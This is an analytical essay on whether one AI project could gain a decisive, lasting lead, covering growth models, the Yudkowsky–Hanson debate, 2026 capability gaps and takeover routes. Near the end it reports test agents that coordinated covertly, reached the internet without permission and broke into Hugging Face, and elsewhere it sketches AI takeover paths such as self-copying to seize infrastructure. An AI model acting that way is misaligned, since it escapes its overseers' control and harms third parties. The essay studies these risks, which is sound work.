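Fast progress doesn't by itself widen a lead, because most obstacles to faster research hold back the leader and its rivals alike, and removing those obstacles helps them all. If full automation makes one project's research ten times as fast, a rival that reaches the same stage three months later becomes ten times as fast too.

### Two identical projects, three months apart

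Suppose two projects follow the same path and learn nothing from each other, but one started three months earlier. At any moment the rival is where the leader was three months ago. The ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's is therefore the factor by which the leader's capability has grown in the past three months. That ratio rises only if each three-month period brings a bigger percentage gain than the one before.

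| How capability grows | Leader's capability divided by the rival's |
|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 1.41 at all times |
| As the square of the time since the project started | 1.78 at month 12, 1.11 at month 60 |
| As 1 divided by the time left before a notional date of unlimited growth | 1.25 twelve months before that date, 2 at three months, 13 at a quarter of a month |

If capability grows as the square of time, for example, the leader has 144 units at month 12 and a rival three months behind has 81. If capability is instead one divided by the number of months left until a notional date when it would become infinite, the leader has 1/3 of a unit three months before that date, and the rival, still six months from it, has 1/6.

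The difference in capability between a leader and a rival can grow even while the ratio shrinks. If the leader stays three months ahead and capability grows as the square of time, the difference rises from 63 units at month 12 to 351 at month 60.

All three curves come from one equation in Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, where an AI's intelligence *I* grows at a rate proportional to *I*^α. Intelligence grows as the square of time when α is 1/2, doubles steadily when α is 1 and follows the runaway curve when α is 2. In the equation that researchers use to estimate *r*, α equals 1 + λ − β once AI does all the research on fixed hardware. So the leader's ratio widens if *r* is above 1, stays constant if *r* is 1 and shrinks if *r* is below 1.

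The runaway curve in the table is an extreme case, because an α of 2 requires that discoveries never get harder to find. With an *r* of 1.2 (a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5), the ratio grows much more slowly. If software starts out doubling in efficiency every six months, a three-month lead gives a ratio of 1.4 at first, 1.8 after three years and 2.9 after five. By then the software would be more than 100,000 times as efficient as at the start. Several estimates of *r* are close to 1.2, and at that value an intelligence explosion could be well under way while the leader's ratio had hardly grown.

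### When the pace jumps

A single jump in pace can open a gap much faster. Davidson and Houlden's simulations for Forethought start with software efficiency doubling every three months. Full automation then makes software progress about eight times as fast at the median, so efficiency doubles about every 11 days. Before the jump, a leader three months ahead has software twice as efficient as its rival's. After the jump, the leader completes eight doublings before the rival automates its own research, so the leader's software becomes 256 times as efficient as the rival's, even if *r* is exactly 1 and the leader never accelerates again. Once the rival has automated too, both double every 11 days and the ratio stays at 256.

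The 256-fold gain is large, but probably less decisive than it sounds. Eight doublings are two years of software progress at the old pace. Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of recent AI progress, so those two years count as one year of AI progress overall. The leader would have turned three calendar months into roughly the advantage that a year's lead gives today.

### A ceiling closes the gap again

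Both projects face the same ceiling on what software can get out of a fixed set of computers, and the rival reaches it three months after the leader. Suppose software performance can double ten times before reaching the ceiling, and the doublings take 4, 2, 1, ½, ½, ½, ½, 1, 2 and 4 months.

| Month | Leader's software | Rival's software | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
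| 9 | 128 | 4 | 32 |
| 10 | 256 | 8 | 32 |
| 12 | 512 | 128 | 4 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 609 | 1.7 |
| 19 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |

The leader is more than ten times as far along as its rival for about three months, and by month 19 it has no software advantage. It could keep an advantage only by using those months to do something with a lasting effect, such as stopping the rival or designing chips that raise the ceiling.

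### Unequal computers

Real projects differ from the start. Suppose both have automated their research, but the leader has twice as many computers. At the same level of software it has twice the research effort, and with a λ of 0.6 it makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. If *r* is exactly 1 and the rival's software level doubles every six months, the leader's doubles every four. If they start with equal software, the leader's level is about four times the rival's after two years and 17 times after four. With equal numbers of computers, the ratio between them would have stayed constant.

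If *r* is 0.5 (λ = 0.5, β = 1), the ratio between the two projects' software never exceeds 2. If software quality has a ceiling, both projects eventually run equally good software, and the leader's only remaining advantage is its extra machines.

Yudkowsky suggested that a project wanting to stay ahead should look for the cleverest researchers if algorithms matter most, and for the most computers if hardware matters most. If research is fully automated, there is less of a choice between the two, because the researchers are then programs running on those computers.

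### Chimpanzees and China

These calculations all assume that the rival can't learn from the leader. Yudkowsky asked why, if knowledge brings increasing returns, the country with the most knowledge isn't pulling further and further ahead. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by about 3 per cent, because China could cheaply import what other countries had already worked out.

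Hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) pulled further and further ahead of chimpanzees, which could not copy hominid genes. Yudkowsky argued that if chimpanzees had been able to copy those genes, hominids would not have got far ahead, however strongly one improvement to the brain led to the next.

At the growth rates he quoted, copying halves the gap between two economies about every 15 years, which is too slow to help a rival in a race that lasts months. The size of the lead depends on how fast the rival copies compared with the growth that copying has to offset. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every month and the rival's, without copying, doubles every two months. The ratio between them then keeps doubling every two months. If the rival also copies enough each month to close a tenth of the gap, counted in doublings, the gap stops growing at five doublings, a factor of 32,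 because a tenth of five is the half-doubling that the rival loses each month. If it can close half of the gap each month, the lead levels off at a factor of two. Copying therefore limits the ratio, unless the leader keeps accelerating and the copying does not.

Yudkowsky built his "extremely local" and "extremely global" scenarios largely around this difference. In the local scenario, projects are secretive and so different in design that an AI finds it easier to download a large dataset and relearn everything than to import what another AI has learned. The leading AI can also spread over more hardware and remain a single mind with one set of goals. Its seven-day lead becomes decisive late in the process, perhaps when it understands proteins well enough to build new machinery with them.

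In the global scenario, slow connections inside a large AI force it to split into parts that each pursue their own goals. Nobody solves 90 per cent of the protein problem before somebody else has solved 88 per cent. The scenario ends with a great deal of trade and nobody in charge.

A seven-day lead becomes a 100-fold advantage only if capability doubles about once a day. If it doubles every six months, the advantage is about 3 per cent, and if it doubles every 11 days, as in Forethought's median case, about 50 per cent. The scenario also requires that the rival can copy very little within a week.

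To show how high returns could outweigh all the other conditions, Yudkowsky used a case he found implausible, in which a simple trick gives its finder superintelligence five seconds later. No runner-up is likely to find the same trick in that time, and it hardly matters whether projects keep secrets or use incompatible designs. The logic is sound, but the argument depends entirely on the size of the returns, and measured returns are far lower.

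### Hanson's case for many small innovations

Hanson thought the main disagreement was about locality. According to the summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he put the chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 per cent. Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 per cent.

They disagreed mainly about what makes an AI better. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its most basic design choices, from its content, the separate knowledge and skills it contains. If AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, and developers share enough standards to exchange it, the whole industry may grow very quickly while no project gets far ahead. To get far ahead, a project would need a long series of powerful insights into architecture, each making it just good enough to find the next. Twenty insights that each doubled its effectiveness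 would together multiply it by about a million, and Hanson thought even this would be "nowhere near enough".

He was responding to a scenario in which an AI starts on a small project's machine in a basement and becomes stronger than the rest of the world combined. A leading AI company in 2026 starts with a substantial share of the world's AI research, so it could get there with far fewer doublings.

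After debating Yudkowsky in person in 2011, Hanson gave several reasons to think such insights are rare. Studies of innovation find that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Older AI researchers told him that new architectures are nearly always rearrangements of old ones. And most successes in AI had come when hardware got cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously. The image-recognition breakthrough a year later also fits that description. He did not count fast electronics or the ability to edit code as such insights, because every AI team has them.

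He also said that to break away, the leading AI has to find new insights faster than all the other teams combined, if those teams share their results. Suppose four of five equal projects publish everything, and the fifth reads their work but publishes nothing. The secretive project can draw on the work of all five, while each of the others can draw on the work of four. With a λ of 0.6, the secretive project progresses about 14 per cent faster. If all five keep their work secret, none gains on the rest. Secrecy alone gives a project a large advantage only if it already does a large share of the world's research.

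Hanson's historical evidence supports the same conclusion. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, and humans left chimpanzees far behind, but latecomers to farming and industry still gained a great deal. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people share more standards. A handful of events is weak evidence for a trend, but the explanation is plausible, and AI developers can learn from each other by reading papers, hiring each other's staff and using each other's products.

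Yudkowsky was struck by how incompatible the AI designs of his day were. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many forms, including steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, and then settle on one. Hanson's view has held up better here, since the Transformer became the common basis of language models. Yudkowsky conceded part of the point in 2013, writing that open-source chess programs had "undeniably" led to faster progress by letting programmers share improvements to their algorithms. This and Hanson's argument moved him significantly towards thinking that a world of many competing AIs was possible.

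Hanson was wrong about where the content would come from. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and he had hopes for Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Today's language models got most of their content by training on raw text. But his mistake barely weakens his view of competition, because much of that text is on the public internet, where every developer can get it.

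Yudkowsky made one reply that holds even if Hanson is right about competition between projects. He pointed out that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group will not race ahead of people. A new algorithm can spread from one AI to another, but nobody can install it in a human brain. Even in the global scenario, where many AIs advance together, they could leave people as far behind as humans left chimpanzees.

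### Sell the discovery or keep it

Hanson's world depends on projects having a reason to share. Yudkowsky gives one in his global scenario, where he compares the inventors with the novelist Stephen King, who does better by selling a new novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping it to himself. Suppose a discovery is worth $1 million to each of 100 similar AI projects. The finder gains $1 million by using it, and another $49.5 million if it also sells it to each of the other 99 for $500,000.

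With only two rivals, selling at the same price brings in just $1 million and improves both of the finder's competitors. The finder has even less reason to sell if discoveries compound quickly. Yudkowsky noted that somebody whose trick leads to control of everything within seconds has no reason to sell it for a billion dollars. The incentive to share is therefore strong in a crowded field with slow growth and weak in a race between a few fast-growing projects, which is the case that matters for the argument.

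Hoffman adds that even an AI that improves itself quickly will not break away from everyone else if it would improve faster by trading with them. He modelled an AI that can buy hardware but has to write its own software. If hardware and software matter equally, the AI does best by spending half its effort earning money for hardware and half improving its algorithms. That split stays the same even if hardware gets steadily cheaper or the AI's work gets steadily more valuable. Hoffman concluded that a single winner is unlikely if projects share or license their algorithms, because anyone can then assemble an up-to-date AI whenever doing so is profitable. But the leader may at some point have a substantial advantage if projects keep their algorithms secret.

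AI companies in 2026 keep many of their methods secret, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's report showed. But they need customers to pay for their computers, so they sell access to their AI, and rivals can learn from using it.

### Learning from a competitor's answers

In a technique called *distillation*, a developer trains its model on another model's answers. The developer doesn't need the other model's code or a matching design. Yudkowsky had pointed out that relearning from a dataset is easier than trading the contents of two minds. Distillation lets a rival benefit from this, because the rival can use the leader's product to generate the dataset.

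People disagree about how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) describes how American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI stepped up their efforts against it in the late summer and autumn of 2026. Chinese companies then released no flagship model for about two months, which many people took as a sign that they had depended on copying. In October the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came close to the best American models. Moonshot had already credited its previous model, Kimi K3, to original work on architecture, and 佘 regards K3.1 Pro as the clearest counterexample to the claim that Chinese models are all distillation.

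The counterexample is not very strong. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so it could still benefit from anything Moonshot had learned before the defences were in place. Moonshot also has an interest in denying the accusation. But the release counts against the idea that better defences would stop a rival within weeks.

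### How far behind rivals are in 2026

The best data on catching up come from *open-weight* models, which anyone can download. For each important open-weight release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on an index of many tests.

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
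|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was about six months behind.

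These lags show no clear trend since 2024. If the leaders have sped up over that period, as METR estimated for Anthropic, then a constant lag in days means a growing gap in capability. The calculation for identical projects predicts this when the pace jumps. But the followers have not fallen further behind in time, as they would have if each month of progress by the leaders had made the next month's harder to match.

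The size of the gap depends on the test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of benchmarks for models of all periods, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. They add that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. A model that trails by 130 days on tests can therefore trail by much longer in usefulness. 佘, for instance, puts the gap before Kimi K3 at more than a year.

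The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in the field, scored about the same as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the result in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October.

Some of this gap may become deliberate. Maier describes how Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks on software and reduced it before releasing the weights. This happened too late to explain Epoch AI's October figure, but future comparisons could partly reflect what developers are willing to release. A model half a year behind can still do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise a test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by reverse-engineering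 security fixes that had not yet reached users.

In the autumn of 2026, the leading AI models were almost level. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was level with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it within days. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also puts those two models at the top of the index.

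An overall score can conceal a lead in the field that matters most. Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra first topped the index, it was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind in software engineering. A company that wants its AI to improve its own code might therefore be better off with Fable 5.1, despite its lower overall score.

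### Two refutations in one month

Published scores cover only released models. Rare evidence about unreleased ones emerged in October 2026, when both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October. Anthropic posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the same month and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

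If Anthropic's date is right, its model reached the result ten days before OpenAI's proof was public and cannot have copied it. That makes independent discovery likely but doesn't prove it, since hints and rumours can spread before publication, and people at both companies may have chosen the problem for the same reason. We also can't tell from the release date when OpenAI's AI found its proof, so we don't know who was first or by how much.

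Still, the hypothesis had stood for decades, and two companies' AIs overturned it at nearly the same time. This makes it unlikely that either company was secretly far ahead in mathematics. In human science, too, several people often make the same discovery once the tools for it exist. Once the result was public, other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Rivals would not learn this way about a discovery that a company uses to train its next model, because the company has no reason to publish it.

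### What the public gaps leave out

Raschka notes that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. If the leading company tests a model for four months before selling it and a rival releases its own after one, a public gap of three months means the real gap is six. The public gap can also overstate the lead, since rivals have unreleased models too.

Selling models helps keep the gap between the leader and its rivals small, because rivals can learn from the models' answers and try to match their scores. A company that kept its best AI for its own research, like Hanson's imaginary UberTool, would deprive its rivals of both. It would also lose revenue, and few companies could afford that for long when they must find tens of billions of dollars a year for computing. But if progress becomes fast enough, the leader might need to hold back its best AI for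 only a few months.

Rivals have also kept up despite very unequal computing power. Bogaart and her co-authors report that 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. This may be because ideas spread so well that a country can do without most of the chips. Chips may matter more once AI does the research, because they will then run the AI researchers as well as the experiments. With a λ of 0.6, a sevenfold advantage in computing power would make software progress about three times as fast at the same level of software. The shares are national totals, so the gap between any two projects could be much larger or smaller.

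None of the measurements comes from a time when AI does all the research. Hong tested six models, including the two best, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The 2026 lags were measured between companies whose human staff still do much of the work, change jobs and talk to each other. If AI did all the research, rivals could no longer learn the leader's methods by hiring its researchers, though somebody who stole a copy of the leader's model would get its whole research staff at once. Automation could also make copying faster, since a rival with a million AI researchers could assign many of them to work out how the leader's latest product works.

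## From a large lead to a permanent one

A project can have software 256 times as efficient as its rival's without having stopped the rival from doing anything. The rival still has its computers, its staff and the protection of its government. To make the lead permanent, the leader has to meet four conditions:

- It can turn better software into power in the world, such as weapons, wealth or control of other people's machines.
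- It does so before its rivals catch up or react.
- It is willing to stop them.
- It keeps its position afterwards.

The texts of 2010 to 2013 argued most strongly that the leader would have enough time, on the grounds that self-improvement would be fast. They sketched how software might give the leader power, said less about whether it would use that power against its rivals, and mostly assumed that it would keep its lead.

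### Ordering proteins by email

In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI that starts as software gains power by predicting how proteins fold, ordering custom proteins by email and building molecular machines from them. The first machines are molecular factories, advanced versions of the ribosomes that assemble proteins in living cells.

In the 2010 introduction from his institute, Yudkowsky and colleagues skipped these steps. They wrote that superintelligent AIs with access to data networks and autonomous robots could radically alter their environment, but did not explain how the AIs would get the robots.

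A seven-day lead leaves very little time for this route. The fastest laboratories Yudkowsky mentioned took 72 hours to fill an order, so the leader could complete only two orders, one after the other, before its rival was ready to place its first. Molecular machines unlike anything people have built would have to work almost on the first attempt. The argument that seven days would be enough depends almost entirely on Yudkowsky's belief that a superintelligence could learn from existing data instead of experiments.

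The first step has since happened. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind, predicted the structures of most single proteins in an international contest about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. Its predictions were far more accurate than those of any other entry. By July 2021 DeepMind had published the method, and a group at the University of Washington had a program that was nearly as accurate.

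Molecular factories did not follow. In 2026 Chan and colleagues still listed atom-by-atom manufacturing as a technology that AI might help bring about. Predicting structure means working out a protein's shape from its sequence. To build a factory, an engineer has to solve the reverse problem and find sequences for parts that do a particular job, fit together, move correctly and keep working. Scientists have used AI to design many new proteins, but these are still far from a machine that can build processors.

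AlphaFold's history is evidence against treating protein structure prediction as the threshold beyond which one project can dominate the others. DeepMind had a large lead in structure prediction and gained no power over its competitors. A specialised program was enough to solve the problem, so solving it isn't a sign of general superintelligence. But in Yudkowsky's scenario, a general system that is already far better than people at engineering solves protein folding as a step towards something else, then carries out the remaining steps itself. AlphaFold could not attempt those steps. A much more capable system might still find this route or a different one.

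### Routes that nobody has thought of

Nobody in the eleventh century could have listed what people can do now, only a thousand years later. Chimpanzees cannot understand what humans do, although their brains are similar to ours. Yudkowsky concluded from comparisons like these that there is a significant chance that faster thinking or better mental algorithms would eventually make almost anything possible, perhaps including things that physicists now consider impossible.

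Discoveries can also reveal limits. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, did not know that nothing can travel faster than light. Yudkowsky argued that unknown options should still, on balance, raise our estimate of what an intelligent agent can achieve, because it picks the best of its options and ignores the rest. Suppose ten unknown routes to power each have a 5 per cent chance of working. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is about 40 per cent. If all ten work or fail together because they depend on the same thing, such as whether the AI can do without slow experiments, the probability is only 5 per cent.

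He saw some evidence against the most extreme possibilities. If faster-than-light travel were possible, it would be harder to explain why no aliens have arrived, and if people could travel into the past, we should have met some time travelers. This reasoning counts only against powers whose effects we would already have noticed, so it has no bearing on whether an AI could quickly build a new kind of factory.

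Yudkowsky worried that the argument from unknown possibilities "ought to be impossible to defeat", which would make it insensitive to reality. He could not say how people in a world without such hidden powers would ever discover that there were none. He therefore put the argument at the end of his case and insisted that the rest stand without it.

The argument is a good reason to distrust any safety plan that fails if a superintelligence has surprising options, but a much weaker reason to expect one project to defeat the others. A rival a week behind may have an AI that is nearly as clever, and the options nobody has foreseen include defences as well as attacks.

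### Better weapons

Shulman and Armstrong expected power to come from many generations of new military technology. Chan and colleagues raise a similar concern more cautiously. They argue that states, companies and branches of government can check each other only while none can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. An intelligence explosion could let a state turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace.

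Chan and colleagues also give reasons why this might not happen. New technology requires experiments, special materials and regulatory approval, which AI may not be able to speed up. Rivals may acquire the same abilities, and advances could make the world more stable in areas where defence has the advantage. In cybersecurity, attack and defence are both largely digital, so AI could speed up both. In biology, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make, distribute and administer every dose of vaccine. The same lead in AI could therefore be decisive in one field and nearly useless in another. They do not estimate how large a lead would have to be to prove decisive.

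A small group can also win by means other than superior weapons. Participants in Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book discussed the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. Some objected that the Spanish owed much of their success to European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Another participant replied that an AI could find allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war between humans.

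### Outgrowing everyone else

The leader might not need to fight. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing nearly everything.

Large economies do not generally grow faster than small ones today, so a country's size alone does not increase its share of world output. This could change once AIs and robots do all the work, because a country could then use its output to make more workers. Suppose an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, and two blocs that do not trade with each other produce 60 and 40 per cent of world output. When the larger bloc has grown tenfold, it produces 86 per cent of the total, and when it has grown a hundredfold, 98 per cent.

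The United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks the leader needs more than half of world output. He considers this plausible because Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the United States and its allies already produce more than half. The leader might also have to give up trade, even though no country can make advanced chips by itself. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, an economy that doubled every week would recover in 11 days, but one that doubled every year would need 19 months.

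Davidson had most trouble with the objection that technology spreads. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to advise German manufacturers, for instance, and new kinds of robots would then come off production lines in Germany. Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. The American government would have to forbid many profitable sales to prevent this. Davidson concluded that the leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined effort to stop technology from spreading. He thought this most likely if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. He thought a single company was less likely to manage it than a country, but still found it "strikingly plausible" that one could.

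He set aside the possibility that other countries would use force. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that even a small nation could succeed with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or blockaded it, because leaks and spying would still happen at human speed. But a small country visibly about to outgrow everyone could hardly count on being left alone.

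In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled a leader and a follower that differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. In several illustrative cases, the leader starts with the same six-month period of advantage. The follower catches up if AI development stalls, but the gap grows explosively if better AI directly speeds up AI progress.

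The gap also explodes in a case where AI is only about as productive as a human. Each of the leader's advantages would fade by about a fifth a year if nothing sustained it. But the AI improves with the experience it gains from wider use, and better AI is used more widely. Sytsma made each effect several times as strong as the fading. In the model, an intelligence explosion is therefore sufficient but not necessary for lasting economic dominance.

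The strengths of these two effects are guesses, since there is no precedent to estimate them from. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that its owners can control it. It identifies conditions under which a lead would last, but gives little idea of how likely they are. In the simulations, a follower did much better if it acted while the gap was small. Later action seldom helped against an intelligence explosion.

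The political scientist Jeffrey Ding also argues, in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal About US China Race AI Leadership* (2022), that a nation's economic power depends less on being first with a major technology than on applying it broadly. If he is right, a country with slightly worse AI in most of its factories could do better than one with the best AI in a few laboratories.

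Industrial growth is also much slower than Yudkowsky's route, at least at first. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* divides it into three phases: AIs direct human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally nanotechnology takes over. Yudkowsky's AI goes almost straight to the last phase. If it has to go through the first two, the leader will need many people and existing companies to cooperate, and its rivals will have time to see what is happening.

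### Bostrom's two durations

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) treated the leader's chances as dependent on how long the takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence lasts and how far apart the projects are. If the projects are six months apart, the leader finishes a three-day takeoff before the runner-up begins, but is only a tenth of the way through a five-year takeoff when the runner-up begins.

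According to Hanson's review of the book on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries, and thought a slow one less likely than the others. To estimate how far apart projects would be, Bostrom looked at the gaps between different countries' first nuclear weapons and rockets, which were years or decades. With gaps that long, a takeoff lasting months could be over before anyone else started. The reading notes *Superintelligence* (2020) quote him as thinking that the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast".

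Bostrom also gave a formula, which *Superintelligence 6* summarises: intelligence improves at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. After what he called the crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI, so that effort can grow with the AI's abilities. Grace pointed out that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which is presumably improving at a similar speed. In that case, the leader would start its takeoff with others close behind.

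Gaps between AI developers in 2026 are far shorter than those between nuclear powers. If the real gap between the leaders is a few weeks, the first to begin a year-long takeoff would have very little time alone in it. For the lead to become permanent, the takeoff would have to be much shorter than a year, which is hard to reconcile with three-month training runs.

### A transition shared by many

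In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik explains why he came to doubt that one project would break away. He had leaned towards Yudkowsky's view for years, until a friend argued in 2014 that computing power would hold AI back and that advances would spread through society. Tomasik also found that nearly all past innovations in AI had been small steps. He cites the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, who objected that an AI would have to outpace an economy of seven billion people to become a superpower by itself. Hall argued that, like most ambitious people, it would do better to specialise and sell its services.

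In his review, Hanson compared Bostrom's readers to someone in the year 1000 who hears that a powerful thing called industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might imagine a single blacksmith forging an industry and using it to make the whole town submit to him. Industry actually required thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson expected the same of superintelligence.

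The close race of 2026 fits this picture of shared progress better than it fits a lone project in a basement. Even with shared progress, an AI could take over by other means. Tomasik thought it more plausible that an AI with only human ability would copy itself across the internet, perhaps as software that many people want to install, and then take control of vital infrastructure.

A gradual transition might also produce a winner. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. He imagined the Germany of 1939 transported to 1910. If the AI transition is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be worth as much as those thirty years. If it is 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months would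 be enough. A project might build up such a lead by using everyone's published discoveries while hiding its own. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project or AI would be able to take over.

Kokotajlo later added a note that the argument "made a big mistake". One weakness is that a project four months ahead has an advantage like that of 1939 Germany only if AI speeds up construction as much as it speeds up research. Germany had thirty years' worth of newer factories, aircraft and tanks as well as newer ideas.

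### Time to react

Rivals and governments can also act before they have caught up. In Grace's reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to get away with taking everyone else's. He noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times as productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. Developers now spend tens of billions a year, and a thousand times that is more than all military budgets combined, but productivity in software does not stop soldiers from entering a data centre.

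A fast transition would leave governments less time to decide. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. It illustrates this pace with a version of the twentieth century that runs ten times as fast, in which the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his response to the Soviet ultimatum. AI advisers might help, but people would still decide at human speed.

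Less time does not necessarily favour the leader. Chan and colleagues warn that rivals who expect a decisive lead may threaten or take pre-emptive action. They would have most reason to do so before the leader can use its advantage, while ordinary weapons still work against its data centres and power supply. Secrecy would help, but the leader would have to hide an enormous building programme as well as its research.

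### Would the leader stop its rivals?

Yudkowsky's leader can restrain any competitors "it wishes to fetter", but he did not argue in that passage that it would wish to. The 2010 introduction gave an AI that pursues its own goals a reason to restrain competitors, since almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and competitors use both. This reasoning doesn't directly apply to a company or government that controls its AI.

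The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that von Neumann wanted to attack in 1947, because otherwise the United States would lose its advantage and face a Cold War. According to the essay, the same logic would apply to superintelligence, except that the leader might be able to change a hostile regime without bloodshed.

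America may have had reasons besides moral restraint for its decision. Participants in Grace's reading group doubted that a few atomic bombs would have defeated the Soviet Union, which had recovered from enormous losses in 1941 and 1942. One added that a government would probably refuse a gamble with even odds of world domination and destruction, while an AI that was indifferent to risk might take it. If AI made victory nearly certain, with few losses, the American precedent would be less reassuring.

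Shulman and Armstrong argued that states would race to be first, either to exploit such power or because they distrusted rivals who might have it. This explains why a state would want the lead better than it explains why a state would use it to rule. They also suggested that a state with a decisive lead might enforce safety rules on everyone, which would give it a chance to "go slow". Kokotajlo thought a responsible project might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects. Both policies would still involve stopping rivals, though for a limited purpose.

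### Staying on top

Shulman and Armstrong wrote that a national monopoly on an intelligence explosion could have permanent consequences if the state used it to make its position stable, and they named permanent totalitarianism as a possibility. They did not explain in their abstract how a state would do this, and Yudkowsky's scenario ends as soon as a singleton appears.

Tomasik gives a reason why a large lead might last. Kings depend on people who can turn against them, but the owner of a computer can change its goals so that it obeys. A ruler with such servants could lose power only to an attack from outside, and once it controlled everything, only aliens could mount one. AI also allows far more thorough surveillance than was possible in the 1940s, so a leader might keep its monopoly without a war. Chan and colleagues add that automating the work of the state would reduce the number of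 people whose cooperation a ruler needs.

All this requires AIs that reliably obey. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from each other. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A ruler whose government ran on AIs like these could still face an internal rebellion.

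An alliance also risks splitting after it wins. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom band together and outgrow the other 49. Nothing then prevents 26 of the winners from doing the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer never to form the alliance. A single government can forbid its citizens to break away, and Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold an alliance together.

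Davidson also considers how a dominant country could use space to make its position permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system's resources would have an economy no rival on Earth could match. He expects space to help an already dominant country stay dominant, but not to make a country dominant in the first place unless the race for those resources is itself winner-takes-all.
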